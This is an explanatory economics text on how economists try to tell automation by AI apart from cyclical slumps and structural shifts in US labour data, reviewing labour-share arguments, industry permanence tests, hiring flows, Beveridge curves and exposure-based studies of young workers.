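The labour share equals the real wage divided by productivity, provided that wages and output are adjusted with the same prices. Any error in measured productivity therefore also affects the measured labour share. If a revision raises productivity growth by one percentage point and leaves real wage growth unchanged, a labour share of 60% falls by 0.6 percentage points more than it did before the revision. Strong productivity growth and a falling labour share therefore shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence for automation.

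An AI investment boom raises pay as construction firms and chip companies compete for workers, but rising prices can offset the gain. If the largest gains go to chip makers' profits, the labour share falls, but Bergholt and colleagues found that better investment technology had tended to raise the labour share slightly.

The labour share is the only measure without a question mark in the automation column, because in their model higher automation always lowers it in the long run. But the share also falls when firms gain pricing power or an ordinary recovery begins, so a fall is consistent with automation but doesn't show that automation caused it.

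### Where the method fails

The causes in the table can all operate in the same year. Suppose their annual effects, in per cent, are as follows (the numbers are invented, except that the loss of jobs to automation matches the 20,000 a month in the earlier detection example):

| | Automation | AI investment boom | Fewer workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
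| Jobs | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Real wages | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

AI creates as many jobs through construction and equipment orders as it removes through automation. The total shows rising wages and falling employment, which looks like a shortage of workers. That shortage is the main cause, but the last column does not show that 240,000 people have also lost jobs to automation.

A vector autoregression can in principle do better than this, because the shocks occur in different combinations over many quarters. But it relies on the shocks being unrelated, and here they probably aren't. The same advances in AI encourage companies both to build data centres and to automate office work, and a shortage of workers gives them another reason to automate. If the shocks regularly occur together, the method will misattribute their effects, even with more years of data.

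There is also little data from the period since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 is only 15 quarters. Each equation in Bergholt and colleagues' model has 17 coefficients (four past quarters of four series, plus a constant), which 15 observations can't determine. Their restrictions also apply 16 quarters after a shock, which for a shock in late 2022 is the end of 2026.

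Economists can make up for the shortage of recent quarters by combining them with earlier ones. A sample from 1983 to the third quarter of 2026 has 175 quarters, but only 15 of them, less than 9%, come after 2022. Estimates from that sample would mostly describe how the economy responded to personal computers, the internet and factory robots. They would apply to AI only if the economy responds to it in much the same way.

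### When the response to weak demand changes

Past relations can also break down without new technology. In *What Explains the Recent Jobless Recoveries?*, Panovska (2017) studied the three jobless US recoveries with a model that splits output, employment and hours per worker into lasting trends and temporary cycles. Her central assumption, which resembles Galí's, is that demand shocks can't affect output in the long run. She estimated the model separately for 1948–83 and 1984–2012 so that the economy's responses could differ between the periods.

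The largest changes were in how firms responded to demand. A demand shock worth 1% of GDP changed employment in the same quarter by 0.12% before 1984 and by 0.59% afterwards. The response of hours per worker rose from 0.10% to 0.31%. In the later period, firms tended to lengthen hours when employment fell for other reasons, whereas hours and employment had previously moved together. Panovska considers this consistent with a shift to "just-in-time" staffing, in which firms use overtime and temporary workers until they are confident that demand will last.

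She then recalculated the three recoveries using the actual shocks but the weaker pre-1984 response of employment to demand. In this calculation, employment grew faster after all three recessions, most clearly after 2007–09. The jobless recoveries were therefore due in large part to the combination of weak demand and employers' increased sensitivity to it.

She estimated that lasting changes in the labour market, such as the disappearance of mid-skilled jobs, had a smaller effect. They lowered employment by a cumulative 0.2% after the 1990–91 recession and 0.3% after the 2001 recession, though neither figure was statistically significant, and by 0.5% after the 2007–09 recession. She found no significant evidence that permanent shocks had become more important relative to temporary ones.

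Her assumption may understate the role of demand, because any permanent damage a long slump does to output appears in her model as a permanent shock. The greater sensitivity of employment is also a structural change, since it reflects how firms manage their staff. In her account, permanent shocks helped to cause the recessions, weak demand then held back the recoveries, and the change in employers' behaviour increased the effect of weak demand on jobs.

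Suppose demand falls short by 2% of GDP in an economy with 160 million payroll jobs. Employment falls by about 380,000 in the same quarter with the pre-1984 response, but by about 1.9 million with the later one. An economist who used the old figure would have about 1.5 million lost jobs left to explain, and could easily attribute them to a new technology if one had just arrived. Panovska's data end in 2012, and the way firms respond to demand may have changed again since then.

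## Whether lost jobs return: industries, layoffs and hiring

Only cyclical job losses reverse when demand recovers, so an economist who can wait for a recovery can check which jobs come back without estimating a productivity trend or assuming how automation affects wages.

Groshen and Potter (2003), economists at the New York Fed, ran a test of this kind in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* By mid-2003, US GDP had risen 4.5% from its low in the 2001 recession, but payrolls were still falling. Groshen and Potter suspected that many of the lost jobs had moved permanently to other industries. If so, employment would lag well behind output, because creating a new job takes longer and is riskier than recalling a worker to an old one.

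*Modeling a Jobless Recovery* (MacDonald and Andolfatto, 2004) showed that, in theory, a jobless recovery follows if new technology favours some sectors over others and spreads slowly, and if workers take time to move. It is harder to show that this explains an actual jobless recovery.

### Sorting industries by what happened to their jobs

Groshen and Potter divided the economy into 70 industries and took four steps:

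1. They measured each industry's job growth during the recession, from the NBER's peak to its trough, and again over the first 12 months of recovery.
2. They subtracted the average for all industries in each period.
3. They classed an industry as structural if it was above average in both periods or below average in both. If it switched sides, they classed it as cyclical.
4. They added up the share of all workers who had been employed in structural industries at the peak.

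In the early 1980s, for example, building contractors and metal producers lost jobs in the recession and regained them in the recovery, so their job changes were cyclical. Railways lost jobs in both the recession and the recovery, and stockbrokers gained jobs in both, so their changes were structural.

The next table applies the method to four invented industries, each with a quarter of all workers.

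| | Job growth in recession | Job growth in recovery | Recession, relative to average | Recovery, relative to average | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car factories | −9% | +3% | −6 | +2 | Cyclical |
| Telecoms | −6% | −4% | −3 | −5 | Structural |
| Hospitals | +4% | +3% | +7 | +2 | Structural |
| Restaurants | −1% | +2% | +2 | +1 | Structural |
| Average | −3% | +1% | | | |

The structural share is 75%. Restaurants count as structural, even though they lost jobs and then regained them as a cyclical industry would, because they did better than average in both periods. Without the comparison to the average, the share would be 50%.

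Groshen and Potter's results for actual recessions were:

| Recession | Share of workers in structural industries |
|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 51% |
| Early 1980s | 51% |
| 1990–91 | 57% |
| 2001 | 79% |

They concluded that structural change predominated in 2001. But the 79% is a share of all workers, most of whom kept their jobs, so it doesn't mean that 79% of job losses were permanent. The method also ignores how far an industry was from the average, so one that beat it by 0.1 points in both periods counts as fully structural.

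The share of workers in structural industries should be compared with 50%, not zero, because about half would be in them by chance if an industry's performance in the recovery were unrelated to its performance in the recession. The 51% share in the 1970s and 1980s is therefore weak evidence of structural change.

Long-run trends can raise the structural share, especially when a recession is mild. Suppose an industry's jobs normally grow one point faster than average. A deep recession lowers that figure by three points and the recovery raises it by three, so the industry's relative growth is −2 and then +4, and it counts as cyclical. If a mild recession and recovery move it by only half a point, its relative growth is +0.5 and then +1.5, and it counts as structural although its trend is the same. The 2001 recession was mild, and Groshen and Potter suggested that better monetary and fiscal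 policy might have damped the cyclical swings, which would leave structural changes more visible.

### Objections to the industry test

The Chicago Fed concluded in December 2003 that shifts between broad industries didn't adequately explain the weak job growth. In 2004 three of its economists, Daniel Aaronson, Ellen Rissman and Daniel Sullivan, also disputed the New York Fed's interpretation of layoffs and hiring.

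The structural share itself depends on the dates chosen for the recession and the recovery.

Suppose moving the dates slightly in the invented example cut restaurants' growth in the recovery from 2% to 0.5%. Restaurants would then fall just below the average, and the structural share would drop from 75% to 50%. With 70 industries the jumps are smaller, but a large industry close to the average can still move the total.

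This weakness matters more for the comparison between 51% and 57% than for the 2001 result, which is far above the others. Groshen and Potter also found that their conclusions changed little when they extended the recovery period to 17 months.

A bigger problem for the test is that it makes the 2007–09 slump look more structural than the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s, although most evidence points to a collapse in demand. The Atlanta Fed Macroblog post *Another view of the structural versus cyclical unemployment question* (2010) repeated the test and found a structural share of 65% after 2007–09, compared with 81% for 2001 on the same definitions.

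The Congressional Research Service's *The Increase in Unemployment Since 2007* (2013) reports that between 2007 and 2010, jobs fell in 18 of 24 industries and unemployment rose in every state. The number of experienced unemployed workers per job opening rose in every industry. If workers had mainly been in the wrong industries, some employers should have been running short of them. Six of the seven studies the report reviewed attributed only 20% to 35% of the rise in unemployment to structural causes.

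The score was probably high because demand was still weak when the Atlanta Fed ran the test, 11 months into the recovery. Construction was still losing jobs, so it counted as structural. The test can't distinguish jobs that return late from jobs that never return, and in a jobless recovery many jobs return late. Groshen and Potter acknowledged this problem, writing that later data would show whether the losses persisted or employment had adjusted more slowly than usual.

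### Temporary and permanent layoffs

Groshen and Potter also examined temporary layoffs, in which the employer and the worker both expect the worker to return when business improves. Workers laid off permanently have to find new jobs. During the four recessions before 1990, temporary layoffs pushed unemployment up, and workers returning to their old jobs brought it down quickly once the recovery began. Temporary layoffs barely rose in 1990–91 and mattered even less in 2001. Groshen and Potter considered this consistent with more structural change, though not proof of it.

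Aaronson, Rissman and Sullivan replied that permanent layoffs had not been unusually high in 2001. Figures from the Congressional Research Service support them:

| Period | Permanent job losers, share of labour force at start | At end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–83 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 2.3 points |
| 2000–03 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.4 points |
| 2007–10 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 3.4 points |

Permanent layoffs made up more of the total in 2001 because temporary layoffs had become rare. Groshen and Potter gave several reasons for this decline that have little to do with whether the work had disappeared. Union contracts often require temporary layoffs when work is slack, but they covered only 9.4% of private workers outside farming in 2002, down from 34% in 1956. Changes to unemployment insurance in the 1980s also made frequent layoffs more expensive for employers.

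Firms had also turned to temporary staffing agencies. The industry that includes them grew from 214,000 jobs in 1972 to almost four million in 2000, and accounted for 39% of the payroll jobs lost in the 2001 recession. An agency worker whose assignment ends usually has no job to be recalled to, so the loss counts as permanent. But the agency's customers will want more workers when orders pick up, as they did after 2009. A firm may therefore need someone to do the same work later, even after a permanent layoff.

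The Chicago Fed economists also argued that the problem was weak job creation rather than unusually high job destruction. Groshen and Potter had reported similar facts in 2003. In the data they used, layoffs and new hiring both fell slightly in 2002. The two sides disagreed about what this meant. If work were moving from declining industries to growing ones, the growing industries should have been adding jobs quickly. Groshen and Potter explained the slow hiring by arguing that uncertainty and tight finance discourage firms from creating new positions more than from recalling old staff. This is plausible, but it would make the jobless recovery partly cyclical, because hiring should pick up when conditions improve.

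### Lilien's measure of dispersion

Economists had already had a version of this argument in the 1980s. David Lilien argued in 1982 that shifts in demand between sectors, and not changes in total demand, caused at least half of the cyclical variation in US unemployment after the Second World War. Lilien measured these shifts by how much job growth differed between sectors:

σ = √[ Σ sᵢ × (gᵢ − g)² ]

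Here sᵢ is an industry's share of employment, gᵢ is its job growth and g is total job growth. For the four invented industries, σ is 4.9 percentage points in the recession and 2.9 in the recovery. Lilien found that σ tended to be high when unemployment was high, and took this as evidence that people were out of work because jobs were moving between industries.

Abraham and Katz (1984) showed in *Cyclical Unemployment* that ordinary swings in demand can produce the same relation. Suppose the economy has two equally large sectors, services and manufacturing. Jobs normally grow 3% a year in services and 1% in manufacturing. Each percentage point of GDP growth above or below trend changes job growth by 0.2 points in services and one point in manufacturing.

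| GDP growth | Job growth in services | Job growth in manufacturing | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points below trend | 2.6% | −1.0% | 1.8 |
| On trend | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 points above trend | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.2 |

Dispersion is highest in the slump in this example, even though only total demand changes, because the slow-growing sector is also more sensitive to demand. This was broadly true of American industries. Dispersion can also rise in recessions if sectors differ in sensitivity and downturns are steeper than recoveries.

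To see how large the effect could be, Abraham and Katz fed the actual swings in US output from 1950 to 1982 into a model of 11 sectors with no sector-specific shocks. The simulated correlation between dispersion and unemployment was 0.29, compared with 0.28 in the real data. This doesn't prove that demand was responsible, but it shows that the correlation can arise without sectoral shifts.

Abraham and Katz then used job vacancies to tell the two explanations apart. If work is moving between sectors, the growing sectors should have many openings, so vacancies should rise with dispersion. If total demand is weak, vacancies should fall as dispersion rises. They used newspaper help-wanted advertising as a measure of vacancies and found that it fell when dispersion rose, which pointed to weak demand.

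Finally, they tried to improve the measure of sectoral shifts. When they removed only the effect of unexpected changes in the money supply, a one-standard-deviation rise in dispersion was associated with a 0.96-point rise in unemployment. When they also removed movements common to all industries, the figure fell to 0.28 points and was no longer statistically significant.

Later research leaves some role for sectoral shifts. *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment Reconsidered* measured these shifts by how much stock returns differed between industries and attributed about 40% of unemployment to them on average, though cyclical shocks explained more of the variation in unemployment over time. Both findings can hold if jobs are always moving between industries, which keeps some people out of work in good years and bad.

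Shocks that hit some industries harder than others can also have little effect on unemployment if people stop entering the industries in trouble. *A Multisector Equilibrium Search Model of Labor* (2016) found this pattern in construction, where more workers left and fewer arrived. An industry that AI is shrinking could adjust the same way, with little unemployment among its former workers.

### Hires, layoffs, quits and vacancies

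Payroll growth is a small difference between two large flows, hires and separations. Separations include layoffs, quits and retirements. The same fall in payrolls can come from more layoffs or from fewer hires, and so can the same rise in unemployment. If people enter unemployment at rate s and leave it at rate f, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of unemployed people find jobs, the unemployment rate settles at s/(s + f). Barnichon and Figura (2010) note in *What Drives Movements in the Unemployment Rate?* that US unemployment closes half of any gap from this level in about a month, so the formula works well for quarterly data. If s is 1.5% and f is 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. It rises to 5.7% if either s increases to 1.8% or f drops to 25%, but only the increase in s involves more people losing or leaving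 jobs.

Vacancies help explain why f has changed. The Beveridge curve is the usual downward-sloping relation between the vacancy rate and the unemployment rate. Weak demand moves the economy along the curve, to fewer vacancies and more unemployment. If workers don't suit the available jobs, the curve shifts outward, so unemployment is higher at the same vacancy rate.

To measure the two effects, Barnichon and Figura used a matching function, which predicts how many unemployed people find work:

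hires from unemployment = m × U^0.62 × V^0.38

U is the number of unemployed, V is the number of vacancies and m is the efficiency of matching. Dividing by U shows that f depends on vacancies per unemployed person, raised to the power 0.38. If that ratio falls by 20%, f should fall by about 8%, for example from 30% to 27.6%. If f actually falls to 25%, the extra drop of 2.6 percentage points counts as lower matching efficiency.

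Barnichon and Figura then split changes in unemployment into three parts:

- labour demand, which covers vacancies and layoffs
- labour supply, which covers quits, movements into and out of the labour force, and demographics
- matching efficiency.

In US data for 1976–2009, labour demand explained about three quarters of the cyclical variation in unemployment, and movements into and out of the labour force explained most of the rest. Matching efficiency usually mattered little, but its decline added about 1.5 percentage points to unemployment in the 2008–09 recession. Temporary layoffs tended to rise first, followed a quarter later by a fall in vacancies and a rise in permanent layoffs, and a quarter after that by a response in labour supply.

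An outward shift in the Beveridge curve is not reliable evidence that unemployment will stay high. Diamond and Şahin (2014) found in *Shifts in the Beveridge Curve* that the US curve had shifted outward in seven of the eight completed cycles since the early 1950s. In three of those seven, unemployment later fell below its previous low. The only cycle without an outward shift included the 2001 recession. This fits poorly with Groshen and Potter's view that the 2001 recession was the most structural of those they considered, because the curve should have shifted outward if workers were struggling to move to new industries.

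The Beveridge curve also shifts for different reasons. *The Shifting Reasons for Beveridge-Curve Shifts* attributes the shifts of 1960–2000 to demographic changes in the flow into unemployment, the shift after 2009 to poorer matching of workers to jobs, and the most recent shifts to workers' eagerness to switch jobs. Poleg's *The Beveridge curve remains outward-shifted* reports that the job-openings rate has averaged about 0.4 points higher since 2023 than its 2010s relation to unemployment would imply, but the gap doesn't identify a cause.

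### Why a hiring freeze looks like automation

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees, of whom 30 leave every month. One expects weaker sales, and the other has software that can do some of the work. Both cut hiring from 30 people a month to 20, so each shrinks by 10 people a month without layoffs and advertises fewer jobs. If many companies do the same for either reason, quits also fall because people have fewer jobs to move to, and new graduates and other job seekers take longer to find work.

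Barnichon and Figura's decomposition counts both companies under labour demand, which in their terms covers everything employers decide about vacancies and layoffs, whether because of a lack of customers or new software.

More elaborate models have the same problem. Ahn and Rudd (2024), in *(Re-)Connecting Inflation and the Labor Market*, build on an approach from 1989 that identifies causes by their immediate effects:

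| | Weak demand | Work moves between sectors | More people seek work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Down | Up | No change |
| Unemployment | Up | Up | Up |
| Labour force participation | Down | Down | Up |

Ahn and Rudd found that shocks to total activity were the main source of labour market fluctuations over the business cycle. If AI lets companies hire fewer people and creates no openings elsewhere, vacancies fall, unemployment rises and some people stop looking for work. Their model would classify this as weak demand, so a similar finding for the 2020s would not rule out automation.

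Monthly hires and separations are also too large to reveal a small effect. If 3% of 160 million payroll employees leave their jobs each month, employers have to hire 4.8 million people to keep payrolls steady. A 0.4% drop in that hiring would be enough to produce the loss of 20,000 jobs a month in the earlier detection example.

A freeze and automation should look different once orders recover:

| After orders recover | Cyclical hiring freeze | Automation |
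|---|---|---|
| Vacancies for the same roles | Return | Stay low |
| Overtime and temporary staff | Rise before permanent hiring | Rise less |
| Output per worker | Rises, then falls back as firms hire | Stays higher |
| Quits | Recover in most occupations | Stay low where software does the work |

Involuntary part-time work can also help distinguish AI-driven jobless growth from a cyclical slowdown before the recovery. People whose employers have cut their hours already have the skills for their jobs, so a skills mismatch can't explain a rise in their number. Between 2007 and 2010 their number roughly doubled, to 8.9 million, and it rose in every industry the Congressional Research Service examined. A rise that includes cooks and shop assistants suggests weak demand more than software that does office work.

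None of these signs is conclusive. Jobs can return even after automation. In the earlier example, a company reorganised around AI needed only 91 people to make the 100 units that once took 100, but if sales rose by 10% it would need 100 people again. Jobs can also fail to return after an ordinary slump, because people who are out of work for years lose skills and employers become reluctant to hire them. A safer test is to compare output per worker in the same kind of work before and after the recovery.

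### Why AI is difficult to test this way

Industry figures don't show changes inside an industry. If an insurer replaces 50 claims clerks with 50 software engineers, employment in insurance doesn't change. Groshen and Potter's structural share and Lilien's σ don't change either, although the clerks may need years of training to do the new jobs. If AI reduced office jobs by the same percentage in every industry, and those jobs were equally common in each, dispersion across industries would not rise. Studies of AI therefore often compare occupations, though occupation figures don't show changes in the tasks within an occupation.

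The permanence test also requires a recession and a recovery, and the United States has had no official recession since 2020. If one began in January 2027 and lasted ten months, the first 12 months of recovery would end in November 2028. The official dates might not be available until later. The NBER announced the November 2001 trough 20 months afterwards, and with the same delay it would announce this one in July 2029.

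An analyst could run the test sooner by comparing periods of low and high growth instead of recession and recovery, as Mintz did when dating growth cycles. The calculation would still work because the method already measures each industry against the average. But the analyst would have to choose the dates, and slightly different dates could move a large industry from one side of the average to the other and change the result.

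## Comparing workers and firms by their exposure to AI

Economists can compare jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't over the same months, without waiting for a recession and a recovery. A slowdown that hit both kinds equally would leave no gap between them, so a gap that opens as AI spreads could be a sign of automation. But slowdowns rarely hit all jobs equally, and the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly office jobs, which differ from other jobs in many ways besides their exposure to AI.

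### How exposure scores work

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist with. One widely used score comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average:

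exposure = (tasks scoring 1 + 0.5 × tasks scoring 0.5) / all tasks

Suppose a bookkeeper has ten tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0. The bookkeeper's exposure is the average score, 0.6. A roofer with one task at 0.5 and nine at 0 has an exposure of 0.05. Researchers usually rank occupations by exposure and split them into quintiles.

As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, most exposure scores measure what is technically feasible and ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine whether firms adopt the technology. A score of 0.6 for bookkeepers therefore doesn't mean that 60% of them will lose their jobs. A bookkeeper who works faster might also take on more clients.

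Other scores use records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how many conversations with the chatbot Claude concern each occupation's tasks. It also separates conversations in which people hand a task over to the chatbot from those in which they work on it together. Usage data is closer to real adoption, but the index covers only one company's users.

### Difference-in-differences and firm controls

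The basic calculation is a difference-in-differences:

gap = change in exposed jobs − change in unexposed jobs

Using changes removes any permanent difference between the two groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes anything that affects both equally. The remaining difference is the effect of AI only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

That assumption can fail simply because exposed and unexposed people work for different companies. In this invented example, a software company cuts all its staff by 20% and a hospital chain expands by 10%:

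| | Exposed jobs before | Exposed jobs after | Other jobs before | Other jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 | 64 | 20 | 16 |
| Hospital chain | 20 | 22 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 100 | 104 |

Exposed jobs fall 14% and other jobs rise 4%, although neither employer treated its exposed staff any differently. The software company might have shrunk because of high interest rates. To remove this kind of difference, economists add firm-by-time controls to a regression:

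log of expected jobs = firm-and-group effect + firm-and-month effect + group-and-month effect

The firm-and-group effect accounts for each employer's usual mix of staff. The firm-and-month effect accounts for anything that changes employment in all of a firm's groups by the same percentage in a given month. The group-and-month effect is the estimate of interest, and it is zero in the example.

These controls can also remove part of AI's effect. If a translation agency's customers switch to chatbots and the agency cuts jobs equally across all groups of workers, the firm-and-month effect absorbs the loss. The controls can't account for a firm cutting junior office staff first for reasons unrelated to AI.

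### Young workers in US payroll records

The best-known study with this design, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

Across all ages, employment in the sample grew about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew about 4% in the most exposed quintile, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and rose about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three quintiles (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

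The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and a later one reported 16%. With the latest figure of 19%, this looks like a steadily growing effect, but the first two numbers came from regressions with firm controls and the third did not. On the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. With firm controls, the estimate for the most exposed young workers got smaller:

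| Change for workers aged 22 to 25, in log points | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 (p = 0.02) | −10.5 (p = 0.02) |
| Current data, same rules for including firms | −5.3 (p = 0.26) | −12.8 (p = 0.02) |
| Current data, looser rules | −6.8 (p = 0.03) | −11.3 (p = 0.003) |

Log points are close to percentages for changes of this size. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real effect.

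The main estimate halved mainly because job titles were better matched to occupations and titles missing for about 30% of the sample were filled in. This sensitivity to data cleaning is a reason for caution. The estimate for the second most exposed group held steady, so some evidence of a gap within firms remains, but the effect should be largest where exposure is highest. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect is really larger in the second group.

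The ADP sample also has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers' job growth was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the survey, it was only 2.2 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher.

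In professional services, information and finance, the two sources agreed closely, at −23 and −21 points. Most of the disagreement came from education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers did much better than their peers in the survey and slightly worse in ADP. Changes in the survey's population weights may explain some of the disagreement, but an unweighted count of respondents gives −4.7 points, still only about a third of the ADP figure. So there is good evidence of a gap in white-collar industries, but much less for the economy as a whole.

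### Studies that find little or no effect

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, tracked the mix of occupations across the whole workforce for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The mix was changing a little faster than in earlier periods, but according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025), the faster change began before AI was in wide use.

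Their measure is a dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |occupation's share of workers now − its share at the start|

If accountants fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 10% to 12%, D is two percentage points. The index would show a large shift out of exposed work at any age, but it is poorly suited to detecting a small one among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed quintiles in 2022. Even if older workers didn't move, an 11% fall in young workers' employment in those quintiles and a 10% rise in the others would raise D by only about half a percentage point, so the two studies are compatible.

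Unemployment has not risen more among exposed workers either. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), reports that unemployment has risen 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed. This is good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed jobs. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked are in neither group. Unemployment among recent graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026.

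Government payroll-tax records offer some support for the ADP findings. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker that compared industries within states. It found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers right after ChatGPT's release, though part of that decline may have begun earlier. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, using US data up to 2024, found that employment grew more in more exposed sectors. Both findings can be true if exposed sectors expanded while hiring fewer early-career workers.

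Evidence from other countries is mixed. SIEPR cites a British study by Bouke Klein Teeselink that found reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. They found that AI changed which tasks people did, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put any effect at under 1%. The Danish study has the advantage of measuring who actually used AI, but people who use AI at work already have jobs, so following them can miss applicants who were never hired.

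Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't has a different problem, which is that growing companies are more likely to buy new software. SIEPR reports that US firms that bought AI services increased employment by 10% over the following two years, but some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board found no evidence that adoption had reduced firms' job postings. In separate work at the Board, Leland Crane and Paul Soto found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, but more slowly than before.

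Job postings are timely but volatile. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at −40% in July and −29% in September. AI didn't become less capable between July and September, so much of that gap must reflect something other than AI's capabilities.

These comparisons miss changes in tasks within an occupation, which may matter more than the changes they capture. Money and Banking cites research finding that these task changes account for most of AI's impact so far.

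### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternatives by adding controls to a comparison of occupations. This analysis uses firms observed since 2018 and measures how much less employment grew for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed:

| Control | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
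| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates could explain the gap if occupations exposed to AI were more sensitive to them, but controlling for rate sensitivity hardly shrinks it. The most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction work, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, so they may understate how much the 2022 increases reduced office hiring.

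The evidence from timing is mixed. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that postings for exposed jobs began falling faster in 2022, before ChatGPT. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening after interest rates peaked and began to fall. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of their analysis, the declines weren't notable until 2024, when AI was more capable and more firms were using it. The early part of the decline is therefore the hardest to attribute to AI.

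Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Young workers' employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline had reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped there, but the gap widened by another 17 points.

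That argument is reasonable, but the speed of the decline counts against an AI explanation. The 13-point fall from mid-2020 to November 2022 averaged about 5.4 points a year, and the further 17-point fall to June 2026 averaged about 4.7. Exposed jobs therefore lost ground no faster on average after ChatGPT came out than before. AI may have started driving the decline just as the pandemic effect faded, or the decline may be part of a longer trend that has little to do with either.

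**Taxes on research.** From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, including software development, over several years. A company with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of domestic development costs could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite making no profit. That could have reduced hiring of programmers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results after excluding technology firms or computer occupations, so the tax change can't explain most of the gap. The gap also continued to widen after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

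**Offshoring and remote work.** Work that people can do from home is also easier to send abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at occupations that are hard to do remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists, and found that young workers in those more exposed to AI still fell behind. This is only a partial test of offshoring, because the group also includes bookkeeping clerks, whose work companies do send abroad, and the payroll records don't cover firms' foreign offices.

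Remote work might also hurt beginners by making them harder to train. Peter John Lambert and Yona Schindler found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on ADP data, the AI effect grew. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, so the result seems to depend heavily on the data source.

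Controlling for education halves the gap. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 points to +3, which includes zero. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic made recent graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of that effect. Exposed young workers also fared worse than less exposed ones in occupations with few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

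The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from comparing the ways people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by how people use Claude and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the automation score was associated with about 10% lower employment among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was under 4% for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Employment was not similarly lower in occupations with more collaborative use. Interest rates or a tax change wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, but it is still a correlation, and the occupations differ in other ways.

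### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

A simpler method compares employment in exposed work with its own past trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in a November 2026 report. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had followed its 2005–19 path. The researchers attributed the shortfall to a lack of hiring, but cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it.

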